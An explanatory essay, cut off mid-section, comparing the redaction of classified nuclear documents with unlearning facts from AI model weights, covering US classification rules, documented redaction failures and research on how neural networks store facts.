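# Where the analogy between redacting documents and cleansing model weights breaks down

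## What is being compared, and why does the question arise now?

Redaction, also called sanitization, removes the secret parts of a document so that a government can release the rest. The familiar result is a page with black bars over some of its lines. An artificial intelligence (AI) model stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than as lines of text that can be blacked out. Researchers have developed methods, called unlearning, that change the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on certain material. Redaction and unlearning both aim to remove a secret and keep everything else, which raises the question of whether an agency could train a model on classified documents, cleanse its weights, and then publish it like a redacted report.

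In a hypothetical case, a weapons laboratory holds a 40-page report, and one sentence in it says that an alloy fails at 412 °C. The government considers that number secret and the rest of the report harmless. The laboratory's archive also holds 400 other papers that rely on the number, whether or not they print it.

### How the report becomes releasable

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category of secrets called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or moved to another category. Most other American secrets are classified under presidential order, and many are declassified automatically on a set date or after a set event. Restricted Data has no automatic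 expiry, so an authorized official has to act before any of it can become public.

The working rules are in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 1045). The Department of Energy put the present version in place with a 2018 rule of the same name. The department's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would make Part 1045 expire on 13 July 2031 unless the department extends it. The definitions relevant here were still in the Code on 6 August 2026.

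Those definitions separate information from matter. Information is the facts or knowledge, regardless of the medium. Matter is the medium, which includes paper, electronic files, email, and any other "information or data presentation or representation regardless of physical form or characteristics". In the example, the failure temperature is information. The report, the 400 papers, a photocopy of one page, and an email that quotes the number are all matter.

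Declassification therefore has two meanings. The Department of Energy can decide that the information itself no longer needs protection. The official in charge weighs criteria that include whether knowledgeable observers already know the fact, whether publishing it would help another state or a terrorist group towards a weapon, and whether the public would benefit. If the department declassified the number 412 this way, no document would need protection because of it. Alternatively, the department can keep the number secret and decide that a particular piece of matter "no longer contains or reveals classified information". Redaction depends on this second kind of decision. Removing one sentence allows the report to be declassified while the failure temperature stays classified.

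The words "or reveals" mean that redaction requires more than deleting a string of characters, because a document can reveal a fact without stating it. The rules even let officials classify a compilation of facts that are each harmless on their own.

Several people handle a document before its public release. The first is usually a derivative classifier, a subject expert who compares the document with classification guides, the written instructions that say which specific facts are secret. The classifier then marks the document, and can also mark individual paragraphs, sentences or phrases, which is called portion marking. For Restricted Data, the rules require a portion mark only on the title or subject line, and each agency sets its own policy for the rest of the document. A reviewer may therefore receive a report marked "Secret" at the top and bottom of every page, with no indication of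 which sentence made it secret.

A derivative classifier may remove Restricted Data from a document only for readers inside the system. Even then, the classifier's own agency must have written the document, the secret portions must be marked, and an authorized person must review what remains. A version for the public must go to the Department of Energy (or, for some information on the military use of weapons, to the Pentagon), where only officials with declassification authority may identify the portions to remove.

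When someone asks for a document to be declassified, officials generally have to review it line by line. They check the text against the current classification guides, withhold what is still classified, and tell the requester how to appeal. The Energy Department posts the redacted version on OpenNet, its public database. It does not have to repeat a review done in the past two years. It also refuses requests for mandatory declassification review of weapon blueprints and technical designs if the only classified information in them is Restricted Data, so the most sensitive documents may never be reviewed this way.

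Until a decision is made, matter that may contain Restricted Data is protected at the highest classification level it might contain. If no guide covers the subject, the document goes to the department's Director of the Office of Classification, who has 30 days to say whether existing guidance settles the question and 90 days from receipt to report the result of a new ruling. In the meantime, the document is treated as at least Secret, the middle of three levels.

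Redacting the alloy report is manageable. An official reads 40 pages, finds the sentence, looks for other passages that disclose the number, and removes them all. A colleague can check the work by reading the same 40 pages. The 400 related papers stay in the vault, and each gets its own review if someone requests it.

### What training does with the same archive

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. The weights are the numbers it uses in this computation. RAND, an American research institute, describes them as learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities and come from training on massive datasets. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, gives the size of one copy of a 70-billion-weight model's weights as about 130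 gigabytes.

Training sets these numbers by trial and correction. The program predicts the next token of a text, compares the prediction with the token that really follows, and computes a measure of error, which engineers call the loss. It then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. In symbols, if w is one weight, L the loss and η a small step size, then

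new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

where ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss grows as that one weight grows. Suppose the text is the secret sentence about the alloy. After the words "fails at", an untrained model spreads its guesses over many numbers. The correction makes "412" slightly more likely the next time a similar sentence comes up. A single step of this sort can shift billions of weights, each by a minute amount, and the program then moves on to the next passage. Ordinary training keeps no record of which passage caused which shift.

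Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Few organizations can afford to train a large model from scratch, so most start from one that already handles language well. Carlson and the team at Sandia started from Llama, a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. They fine-tuned the models with two passes over about 2 billion tokens of scientific papers from January 2024 onward. Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as the original training, but it alters weights that already carry everything the model learned earlier.

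A model can also use a document without being trained on it. An operator supplies the text along with a question, and the model computes an answer from both without changing its weights. Removing a secret supplied only in this way is an ordinary record-keeping problem, because the model retains nothing once the operator deletes the document and the record of the exchange.

Unlearning is an attempt to reverse some of the effects of training. An engineer selects a forget set, the material whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the material whose influence should stay, and then uses both sets to change the weights again.

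Choosing a forget set is already awkward in the alloy example. The laboratory trained its model on the whole archive, so the number 412 affected the weights through the one sentence that states it and through the 400 papers that depend on it. If the forget set contains only the sentence, the model may still retain the number from the 400 papers. If it contains all 401 documents, the engineer is trying to remove a lot of harmless metallurgy that was the reason for sharing the model. The redactor of the report never faced this choice, because the other papers were separate documents that nobody was proposing to publish, whereas the model's weights combine the influence of all 401 in one file.

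A model is also hard to inspect after unlearning. Redaction leaves the rest of a document unchanged, but unlearning may change any of the weights, including those that unrelated abilities depend on. A reviewer also can't read through the weights to find what the engineer missed, as they could with a redacted document.

### Would a file of weights count as matter?

Part 1045 does not mention weights, so counting them as matter is an inference from its definitions, though a fairly strong one. A file of weights is electronic, and one definition covers any representation of data, regardless of form. The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy on how the department may use such systems, describes generative AI as models that emulate the structure and characteristics of their input data, which comes close to calling them a representation of that data.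 The definition of classified matter is even broader, covering anything in physical or electronic form that contains or reveals classified information.

The definition of classified matter makes no exception for tools, so a model can qualify even if it is a tool rather than a record. A calculator that displayed 412 whenever someone typed in the name of the alloy would be classified matter too.

The "contains or reveals" test is hard to apply to model weights. No stretch of the file spells out the failure temperature, so whether the weights contain it is open to argument. Whether they reveal it seems simpler to decide, at least before cleansing. If a user asks the model at what temperature the alloy fails and gets the right answer, the model has revealed the secret. After cleansing, the same user may get a refusal or a wrong number, while a more persistent user who rephrases the question or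 trains the model a little further gets 412 again. Reviewers of paper documents could mostly manage without a measure of how much effort a reader may need before a fact no longer counts as revealed, and Part 1045 doesn't give one.

Some people in the industry take the inference for granted. *Securing Sensitive AI*, a blog post by the technology company Everforth ECS, states that models trained on sensitive data inherit that data's classification. A company blog has no legal authority, but this position is consistent with the regulation's approach of protecting first and deciding later. Another provision of Part 1045 also supports it by requiring a review of any unreviewed output from a classified computer system that carries Restricted Data markings. Weights copied off such a system would be output in the ordinary sense of the word.

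If weights are matter, part of the document procedure applies to them easily. The rules require officials to mark flash drives and discs as far as practicable, and a drive holding 130 gigabytes of weights can carry a "Secret" label. Portion marking does not work for weights, because it requires sections that someone can reasonably separate, and nobody has a method for labelling one weight secret and its neighbour unclassified. An official preparing the weights for public release would therefore have no classified portions to remove.

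### Why the question is live

The three US laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have jointly built a prototype language model called Chandler. They belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear stockpile. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* explains that each laboratory has datasets it cannot easily share, so the project used federated learning. Each site keeps its data and trains a copy of the model on them, using its own computers. Software then collects the three sets of weights, averages them, and sends the result back for another round of training. If the three copies hold 0.10, 0.13 and 0.19 at the same position, the shared model gets 0.14.

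Carlson gives the motive in the slides as "Want to share the model without sharing the data". The same motive could apply to releasing a cleansed model, since it assumes that weights may go where documents may not. Here, however, the weights move only between three sites of one agency, under a memorandum of understanding that the laboratories' computing executives signed for the purpose. The laboratories also do not treat the separation of model and data as complete. Sandia Lab News lists ensuring that the model will not memorize or replicate the shared data as one of the tasks still ahead.

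The slides list two bodies of training text: the public scientific papers and a smaller collection from the laboratories, initially about 150 million tokens at Sandia. Neither the slides nor the article describes any of this text as classified. But in the article, Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA's simulation programme, says the agency will need a lasting ability to "train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets".

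The computing infrastructure is moving in the same direction. On 30 June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service, set up with Amazon Web Services, that is the first with enterprise authorization to process Secret Restricted Data. The service will host the agency's first workloads for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to scientific research. Carlson's team is adapting the method behind Chandler for large physics models under the same programme. The NNSA mentioned digital engineering, simulation and data analytics in the new cloud, but did not announce that it would train models on Restricted Data there.

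In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defense official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing ways to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would be trained in an accredited data center. Company staff would see the classified data only in rare cases and with the appropriate clearance. The department would first test how well models perform with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. Models already in classified systems read secret documents to answer questions but did not learn from them. Under the plan, surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would enter the weights for the first time.

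Under the plan, the Pentagon would remain the sole owner of the training data, as Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* also reports. Owning the data does not settle what should happen to the weights, and contracts with AI companies can end abruptly. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who said that by September 2026, after a dispute over contract terms, the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work from Anthropic's models to competitors'. A supplier's model that had only processed secrets could be removed from a classified network with little dispute, but if it had been trained on them, someone would have to keep the weights locked up, destroy them, or find a way to cleanse them.

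Official guidance has so far dealt with what goes into AI systems. On 30 March 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives body that supervises classification across the government, issued a notice forbidding staff to enter classified information into any AI system connected to the internet, or to other outside infrastructure or environments not accredited for such information (ISOO 2026). ISOO advises agencies to bring their security and technology officials together before permitting such use anywhere else. It comes closest to discussing weights in a definition, where it observes that some systems update their internal parameters in response to new information. The notice contains no procedure for declassifying those parameters afterwards. It also rests on Executive Order 13526, which covers ordinary national security secrets but not Restricted Data.

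No later public rule is known to fill the gap. The Pentagon's most recent initiative in the area uses AI to classify information but does not address how to classify AI. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an October 2026 memorandum that orders a small trial of an automated classification system within six months. An earlier notice about the system put the department's paper backlog at roughly 140 million pages, so reviewers are short of time even for documents, which they know how to read.

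A laboratory that wanted to publish a cleansed model today would have to fall back on the general provisions of Part 1045. It would protect the file as Secret Restricted Data or higher and submit it to the Energy Department. An official there, working from guides that list secret facts, would then have to declare that the model's roughly 70 billion weights no longer contain or reveal any of those facts.

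## How do document redactions fail?

Officials sometimes release a document that they wrongly believe no longer contains or reveals a secret. Most recorded failures have one of four causes: an editor covers the secret text without deleting it from the file, an editor deletes the text but leaves a gap whose size reveals what it said, two offices cut different parts of the same document and readers compare the versions, or a reviewer reads a secret without recognizing it.

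### Text that was covered but not deleted

A PDF, the format most agencies publish in, usually stores text and graphics as separate instructions. One instruction places the words "fails at 412 °C" on the page, and another can draw a black rectangle over them. The reader sees only the rectangle, but the words are still in the file, and anyone can recover them by copying that area and pasting it into another document.

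The UK Ministry of Defence made this mistake with a report on the safety of reactors for its future submarines, drafted in 2009 by Commodore Andrew McFarlane, the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator. The ministry declassified the report with some passages blacked out after anti-nuclear campaigners requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. In February 2011 it also appeared on Parliament's website, with the text still present under the black. According to The Register's *Redaction FAIL* (2011), readers could see the hidden passages without copying and pasting, because Google had automatically generated a searchable text version that included them. The press noticed only in April. The ministry then replaced the file with an image of the pages, but the website Cryptome already had a copy of the full text.

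Opinions differed on how much harm this did. The report was marked "Restricted", the lowest of four classification levels, and The Register's writer found the hidden passages dull. Channel 4 News took them more seriously because they reportedly included expert opinion on how the fleet would withstand a catastrophic accident and details of US Navy safety measures. It also pointed out that the UK's National Archives had published guidelines in 2006 that would have prevented the error.

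Six months later, the ministry made the same mistake in a report on weaknesses in its radar systems, according to iTnews' *Brit defence borks redacted document*. The Ministry of Defence's *CN60* (2013), a guidance note for staff who answer information requests, eventually banned redaction software altogether. Staff had to black out the text, print the page, and scan the printout. They could release only the scan, which was an image of the page with no text behind it.

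Other organizations have kept making the error. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign manager, filed a court document with black bars over some of the text. Jon Swaine, a Guardian reporter, read the covered text by pasting it into a new file (*Thank you to everyone who can't redact documents properly*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2019). It revealed that Manafort had shared polling data with an alleged Russian intelligence officer, according to *Manafort Lawyers Accidentally Reveal Trump's Campaign Chair Shared Polling Data* (Fleishman, 2019). In December 2025, copying and pasting also exposed covered text in one of the US Justice Department's released files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Washington Times (2025) identified the document as a filing in a civil case against two executors of Epstein's estate.

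Some redactions fail because of the tools used to make them. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, tested 11 popular PDF redaction tools and found that two of them, PDFzorro and PDFescape Online, could leave the full text under the box. They also searched an archive of more than 10 million US court documents with software that detects filled boxes drawn over text. They found 710 documents, a small share of the archive, with recoverable redactions that had looked finished to the people who made them. Together, these documents exposed 6,541 names.

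Official advice on preventing this failure has hardly changed since the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued *Redacting with Confidence* in December 2005. Nextgov's *NSA issues redacting guidelines* (2006) quotes its central rule, that sensitive information must be "actually removed from the original document", not just hidden from view. The National Archives' *Redaction Toolkit* explains why people get this wrong. In a plain text file, each byte corresponds to one visible character, so deleting the text on the screen deletes the information. Word-processor files also hold things the screen does not show, such as a history of changes, where deleted words can survive. An editor must therefore remove the secret from the file's underlying bits.

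Converting a file to a simpler format is one way to remove hidden text. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes this method in *How do we avoid an accidental breach when redacting information?* (2025). An editor who lacks redaction software can turn the PDF into a basic image and then back into a PDF. The image can't store hidden text, so the new PDF contains only what was visible.

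### Gaps that give away what filled them

Properly deleting a word still leaves a gap, and the width of the gap is a clue to the word. Suppose an official deletes a surname from a memo set in Times New Roman, and a reader knows it was Mills, Woods, Banks or Rands. All four names have five letters, but the font gives different letters different widths. By the widths that Bland and colleagues list, Mills is 4,325 units wide, Banks and Rands are both 5,120, and Woods is 5,802. In 12-point type, Woods is about 3 millimetres longer than Mills, so measuring the gap is enough to tell those two apart, but width alone cannot separate Banks from Rands.

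A PDF saved from Microsoft Word can contain a further clue to the surname. Word's internal letter widths differ slightly from those in the font file. When Word saves a PDF, it adds up the differences from left to right along each line and shifts a letter to compensate once the total passes a small threshold. The shift may be only about a hundredth of a millimetre, but its size and position depend on the preceding letters, including those of the surname. If the official deletes the surname after Word has saved the PDF, the letters further along the line keep their shifted positions, which several of the 11 tools preserve exactly. Bland and colleagues were the first to identify this leak, after spending several months working out how Word calculates the shifts.

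Researchers simulated redactions in New York Times articles to measure how much the remaining letters reveal about a deleted name. They put each name from a list into the same spot in a line, deleted it, and recorded the positions of the remaining letters. Two names could be told apart unless they left those letters in identical positions.

They report the leak in bits, where each bit of information halves the number of equally likely candidates. Their list of 151,671 American surnames amounts to log₂(151,671) ≈ 17.2 bits, so a leak of 17.2 bits would identify any name on it. In 10-point type they found that

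- Courier, a typewriter-style font in which all characters are equally wide, leaks 2.9 bits, because the gap shows only how many letters are missing;
- Times New Roman leaks 8.2 bits through the width of the gap;
- Times New Roman saved as a PDF from Word 2007 to 2016 leaks 12.4 bits through the width and the shifted letters together.

A leak of 12.4 bits shrinks the list by a factor of about 5,400, leaving roughly 28 surnames. Some surnames are far more common than others, so an attacker's best guess is the most common one that fits. In the simulations, this guess was right 28 percent of the time for Times New Roman using width alone, and 59 percent using Word's shifts as well. For Calibri, long the default font in Microsoft Office, it was right 81 percent of the time.

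Names were harder to recover from real documents. Bland and colleagues found 778 vulnerable redactions in three collections of US government records, and tested most of them against a dictionary of about 7 million name entries. Only 3 of the 769 redactions in the two larger collections matched exactly one name. In the largest collection, more than half matched nothing, usually because the dictionary lacked the redacted name in the right form. The rest typically matched several hundred names. The paper's abstract overstates these results when it describes hundreds of redactions as effectively undone. The paper later describes the method more accurately, as a way to rule out candidates that still leaves someone needing other evidence to choose among the rest.

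The method becomes dangerous when the list of candidates is short. In the third collection, the redactions hid countries, nationalities and an acronym, and the method narrowed five of the nine to a single answer. In the alloy report, the failure temperature would be fairly safe, because most fonts make all ten digits equally wide, so the gap would reveal only that the number had three digits. If the laboratory had deleted the name of the alloy instead, a metallurgist with a list of a few dozen plausible alloys could probably identify it.

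The order and length of a document's sections can also reveal what was redacted. In 2006 the Pentagon released a 1968 list of US arrangements with other countries for nuclear weapons, with almost all the text removed, including the countries' names. In *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?*, Burr assumed that the sections were in roughly alphabetical order. Burr used their order and length, and a few phrases that the reviewers had left in, to identify several probable countries, including Canada and the United Kingdom. Burr could not identify the countries in other sections and marked those with question marks.

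Defences against this leak conflict with other things that officials want from a redacted document. The safest is the NSA's recommendation to replace the name with meaningless text in the original Word file before making the PDF. Bland and colleagues also suggest redacting the whole line, or rounding every gap to a fixed width. The Ministry of Defence advised its staff against deleting text from the original, because this changes the layout, which helps readers understand what is left. The ministry's print-and-scan rule therefore stops anyone from copying the hidden text but roughly preserves the width of the gap. In a small test with ten names, turning the page into an image at 300 dots per inch, as a scan does, reduced the leak through width from about 11 bits to about 8. The National Archives tells editors that they may have to disguise the size and shape of what they removed.

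### Different cuts in different copies

A redaction can be technically perfect and still fail because another copy of the document has different holes. The National Security Archive (2019), a private research organization at George Washington University, collects such cases. One is a US government memo about whether the mass killings in Rwanda amounted to genocide, which four reviewers handled over 12 years:

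| Year | What the reviewer did |
|---|---|
| 2001 | Released the whole memo |
| 2003 | Withheld the final paragraph on national security grounds |
| 2007 | Released the final paragraph, but cut a passage on the first page as privileged advice within government |
| 2012 | Restored the passage on the first page and withheld the final paragraph again |

Even without the 2001 release, a reader could have recovered the complete memo by comparing the 2003 and 2007 copies, because no word was missing from both. Someone who holds several versions lacks only the words that every reviewer removed. For two copies with sets of missing words D₁ and D₂, those are the words in D₁ ∩ D₂.

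Even one reviewer can redact the same document inconsistently. The National Security Archive also has a White House email that the same official reviewed twice within weeks, cutting different parts each time and classifying the cuts as Secret both times. Kaplan attributes such differences to individual judgment in *When in Doubt, Redact* (2019). Officials have no firm standards for what to withhold, and they often protect their careers by cutting whatever they are unsure about.

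Nuclear records show the same pattern. Burr compared two releases, from 1999 and 2006, of a 1964 memo on strategic forces by the defense secretary, Robert McNamara. The releases differ on at least 19 pages. The reviewers in 2006 cut numbers of missiles and bombers, but defense secretaries had printed such figures in their public annual reports since the 1960s, so readers could look up some of the missing numbers.

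Cases like these are mostly evidence of needless secrecy, and it's hard to argue that combining the copies of the Rwanda memo harmed anyone. The redactions in the Epstein files, however, were supposed to protect victims. Associated Press reporters repeatedly found a name blacked out in one document but exposed in another version of the same file, according to The Standard's *Government says its fixing redactions in Epstein related files*. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, put the errors at .001 percent of the material. His figure covered cases that victims or their lawyers had reported, so it may leave out names that nobody has complained about.

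Reviewers can address this by finding out what has already been released. The National Archives tells them to look for other copies of the same document and to check that indexes do not reveal the redacted details. In the alloy example, the official who cuts the failure temperature from the report would also have to find the copy that the laboratory sent to another agency ten years earlier. This may take longer than reading the 40 pages, but the search covers a finite set of files.

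### Secrets that reviewers miss

The best evidence on how often reviewers overlook a secret comes from the US Department of Energy. In the late 1990s, Congress worried that agencies had accidentally released nuclear weapons information while declassifying old records in bulk. Under the Kyl-Lott laws, the department rechecked records already open to the public at the National Archives, looking for Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data. Despite its name, Formerly Restricted Data is still classified. It concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, such as stockpile sizes and where the weapons were deployed.

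According to Burr, reviewers had examined over 204 million pages by August 2006. They had found 2,314 pages with Restricted Data and 4,326 with Formerly Restricted Data, in total about one page in 31,000, spread over 2,766 documents. The work had cost nearly $22 million, or about 11 cents per page examined and $3,300 per classified page found.

Four of the department's reports to Congress show wide variation around the average. The figures for August 2006 come from *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (Aftergood, 2006), and the others come from the reports themselves.

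| Report | Pages re-examined | Classified pages found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, May 2001 | about 100 million | 840 | 1 in 119,000 |
| Department of Energy, May 2006 | 2,591,400 | 9 | 1 in 288,000 |
| August 2006, from Aftergood | about 465,000 | 736 | 1 in 630 |
| Department of Energy, May 2007 | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 1 in 3,400 |

The highest rate is more than 400 times the lowest. Much of this difference probably reflects which shelves the reviewers had reached, since some collections contain far more nuclear material than others. The original reviewers were not always at fault. The department traced all nine pages in the May 2006 report to incorrect markings made when the documents were created, which the original reviewers had relied on.

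Training reviewers appears to help a lot. The Department of Energy (2004) reported 315 wrongly declassified documents in 1.36 million pages of older records, or one for every 4,300 pages. In 1.66 million newer pages, which agencies processed after their reviewers were trained, it found three such documents, or one for every 553,000 pages. The two sets of records may have differed in content, so training may not explain the whole improvement.

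These counts could be too low, because they leave out any secret that both the first and second reviewers missed. They could also be too high, because some of the pages they include may have been hardly secret. Burr suspects that many of the pages with Formerly Restricted Data mention only where the United States kept nuclear weapons abroad decades ago, and some of those locations had been public knowledge for years.

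Finding a missed page also does not undo its release. The department could take the page off the open shelves, but a historian who had already copied it would still have the copy. Other agencies ran similar searches. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) counted ten such efforts since 1995, which together removed at least 25,315 records from public access.

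Agencies are now turning to AI to help with this kind of reading, as in the Pentagon's small trial of automated classification, ordered in October 2026. Following the Kyl-Lott example, experienced reviewers could judge such a system by re-reading a sample of the pages it had handled and counting the mistakes. If the software learns from past decisions, it may not have a consistent standard to follow, since four officials arrived at three different versions of the same few pages of the Rwanda memo.

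### What the failures have in common

In each of these cases, the secret was in a specific place. The submarine passages were under particular rectangles, the deleted surname had filled a particular gap, the final paragraph of the Rwanda memo was in one copy but not another, and each missed page was in a box that an archivist could fetch. Someone could therefore locate the error and work out which step had gone wrong. Even Word's tiny shifts, which no reader could see, were specific numbers in the file that software could find and delete.

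Officials could locate the errors, so they could write procedures to prevent them. Turning the page into an image removes hidden text, and replacing a name before making the PDF removes the clues in the spacing. Comparing a draft with earlier releases reveals inconsistent cuts. A trained second reader catches much of what the first missed. These procedures fail when people skip them, as happened with the Epstein filing 20 years after the NSA had explained how to avoid the problem.

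Redaction has never been perfect, and governments release documents anyway. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) suggested that nine missed pages in 2.6 million might be well within what a policy of managing risk, rather than eliminating it, can reasonably achieve. It would be inconsistent to accept an error rate for paper but demand that cleansed weights carry no risk. A fairer requirement would be a measured error rate that officials are willing to accept. For documents, the error rate can be measured because a second reader can count the pages the first one got wrong, and because a missed page exposes only what is printed on it. A similar count for weights would require knowing where in them a fact is stored.

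## Where in a neural network is a fact stored?

Training stores each fact across a very large number of weights, and the network uses the same weights for many other facts. For some well-known facts, researchers can identify parts of a network that matter far more than the rest, occasionally even a single component. But nobody has found a group of weights that holds one whole fact and nothing else, which a redactor would need to cut the fact out.

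### How one sentence reaches millions of weights

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector, a list of a thousand or more numbers, and pass it through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention first moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "at" in "the alloy fails at" can include information about which alloy the sentence describes. A feed-forward step then processes each token's vector separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) reports that the feed-forward steps contain about two-thirds of a transformer's weights and proposes that they work as a kind of memory.

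In their account, a feed-forward layer consists of thousands of neurons, each with two lists of weights, a key and a value. The key determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the value is what the neuron then adds to the output. If x is the input vector, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of neuron i, then

output = Σᵢ max(0, x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x · kᵢ is large when the input closely matches the key. A neuron with a key that matches text about the alloy failing could have a value that makes "412" more likely.

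Geva and colleagues checked this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They picked 160 neurons at random, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron responded to text ending in "substitutes", another to passages about TV shows. They found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average, so most neurons responded to more than one pattern. Neurons also usually acted in combination. A typical text activated between 10 and 50 percent of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases, the word that the layer made most likely was not the top word of any single neuron.

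Training spreads a fact across the weights of the neurons that the input activates. It does not change the weights of inactive neurons, because those neurons have no effect on the error. Each neuron in this model has 2,048 weights, so even if only 10 percent of the neurons are active, correcting a single prediction of "412" changes about 410 × 2,048 × 16 ≈ 13 million weights.

The fact itself is tiny by comparison. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate, obtained using invented facts, that transformers store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. Picking one number out of a thousand takes log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits, so storing the number 412 would take about five weights, plus a few more to link it to the alloy. But training spreads those few bits over millions of weights, nearly all of which also serve other purposes.

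### Why deleting one thing can damage another

The usual explanation for this sharing is superposition, in which a network represents more features than the vector has dimensions, or entries. A feature is a property of the input, such as "written in French" or "mentions a dog". Each feature has its own direction, and the network represents a text by adding the directions of the text's features.

A vector with 1,024 entries has room for only 1,024 directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. Using these extra directions causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. Interference matters less when features are rare, since two rare features seldom occur in the same text.

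*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with very small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

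Three features in two dimensions are enough to show why superposition is a problem for redaction. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) places red, green and blue at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. The same directions could stand for three topics in the laboratory's archive, such as the alloy's failure temperature, density and corrosion resistance.

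| Topic | Direction | After deleting the failure temperature | Squared length left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure temperature | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0% |
| Density | (−1/2, √3/2) | (0, √3/2) | 75% |
| Corrosion | (−1/2, −√3/2) | (0, −√3/2) | 75% |

Before the deletion, a text about density and corrosion has the vector (−1/2, √3/2) + (−1/2, −√3/2) = (−1, 0). To read off a topic, the network multiplies this vector by the topic's direction and replaces negative results with zero. That gives 1/2 for density, 1/2 for corrosion, and 0 for the failure temperature, so the network identifies both topics correctly.

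An engineer now deletes the direction of the secret failure temperature by setting the first number of every vector to zero. The two harmless topics, density and corrosion, each keep (√3/2)² = 3/4 of their squared length, but they now point in opposite directions. A text about density alone can still be identified from its vector. A text about both has the vector (0, √3/2) + (0, −√3/2) = (0, 0), so it can no longer be distinguished from a text about neither.

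The directions in the table are also the toy network's six weights. The deletion set three of them to zero, and two of those three belonged to density and corrosion. The engineer could have avoided the damage by deleting only the pair (1, 0), but that would have worked only because each topic enters the toy network through its own pair of weights. A layer inside a real model receives a vector in which the features are already mixed.

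The toy case exaggerates the damage from a single deletion. Ivanitskiy and colleagues quote a known lower limit on how far n directions of length 1 in d dimensions must overlap:

largest overlap ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For three directions in a plane, the limit is 1/2, and each of the other two loses the square of that, 1/4, when one is deleted. With 1,024 dimensions and a huge number of evenly spread features, the loss falls to about 1/1,024, or 0.1 percent, which would hardly affect the network. The loss grows as more directions are deleted. If 100 of the 1,024 were deleted at random, the remaining features would lose about 10 percent on average. The loss is also greater when the deleted features lie close to the ones that should stay. For example, the feature for an alloy's failure temperature probably lies close to the features for the rest of its metallurgy.

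It is uncertain how well this picture fits large models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks. Four years later, in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) still describe the features of trained networks as usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them. They also point out that a neuron that responds to several features does not prove superposition. Features can lie at right angles to each other and still each involve many neurons. An engineer who knew the direction of one such feature could delete it without harming the rest. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much damage a deletion does in a real model.

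### Tracing a fact and editing it

The best-known attempt to locate individual facts is by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, using a method they called causal tracing, in which they run the same sentence through the model three times. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers record every internal vector. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. In the restored run, they add the same noise but restore one internal vector to its clean value. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried information the model needed for its answer.

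Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward layers contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network look up facts about a subject as the model finishes processing its name.

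They tested the idea by rewriting facts. Their editing method, ROME, treats the values in one feed-forward layer as a lookup table. It works out the key k that the subject's name produces, and the output that would lead the model to the new answer. It then changes the table W so that this key gives that output, while disturbing the entries for other keys as little as possible:

new W = W + u (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

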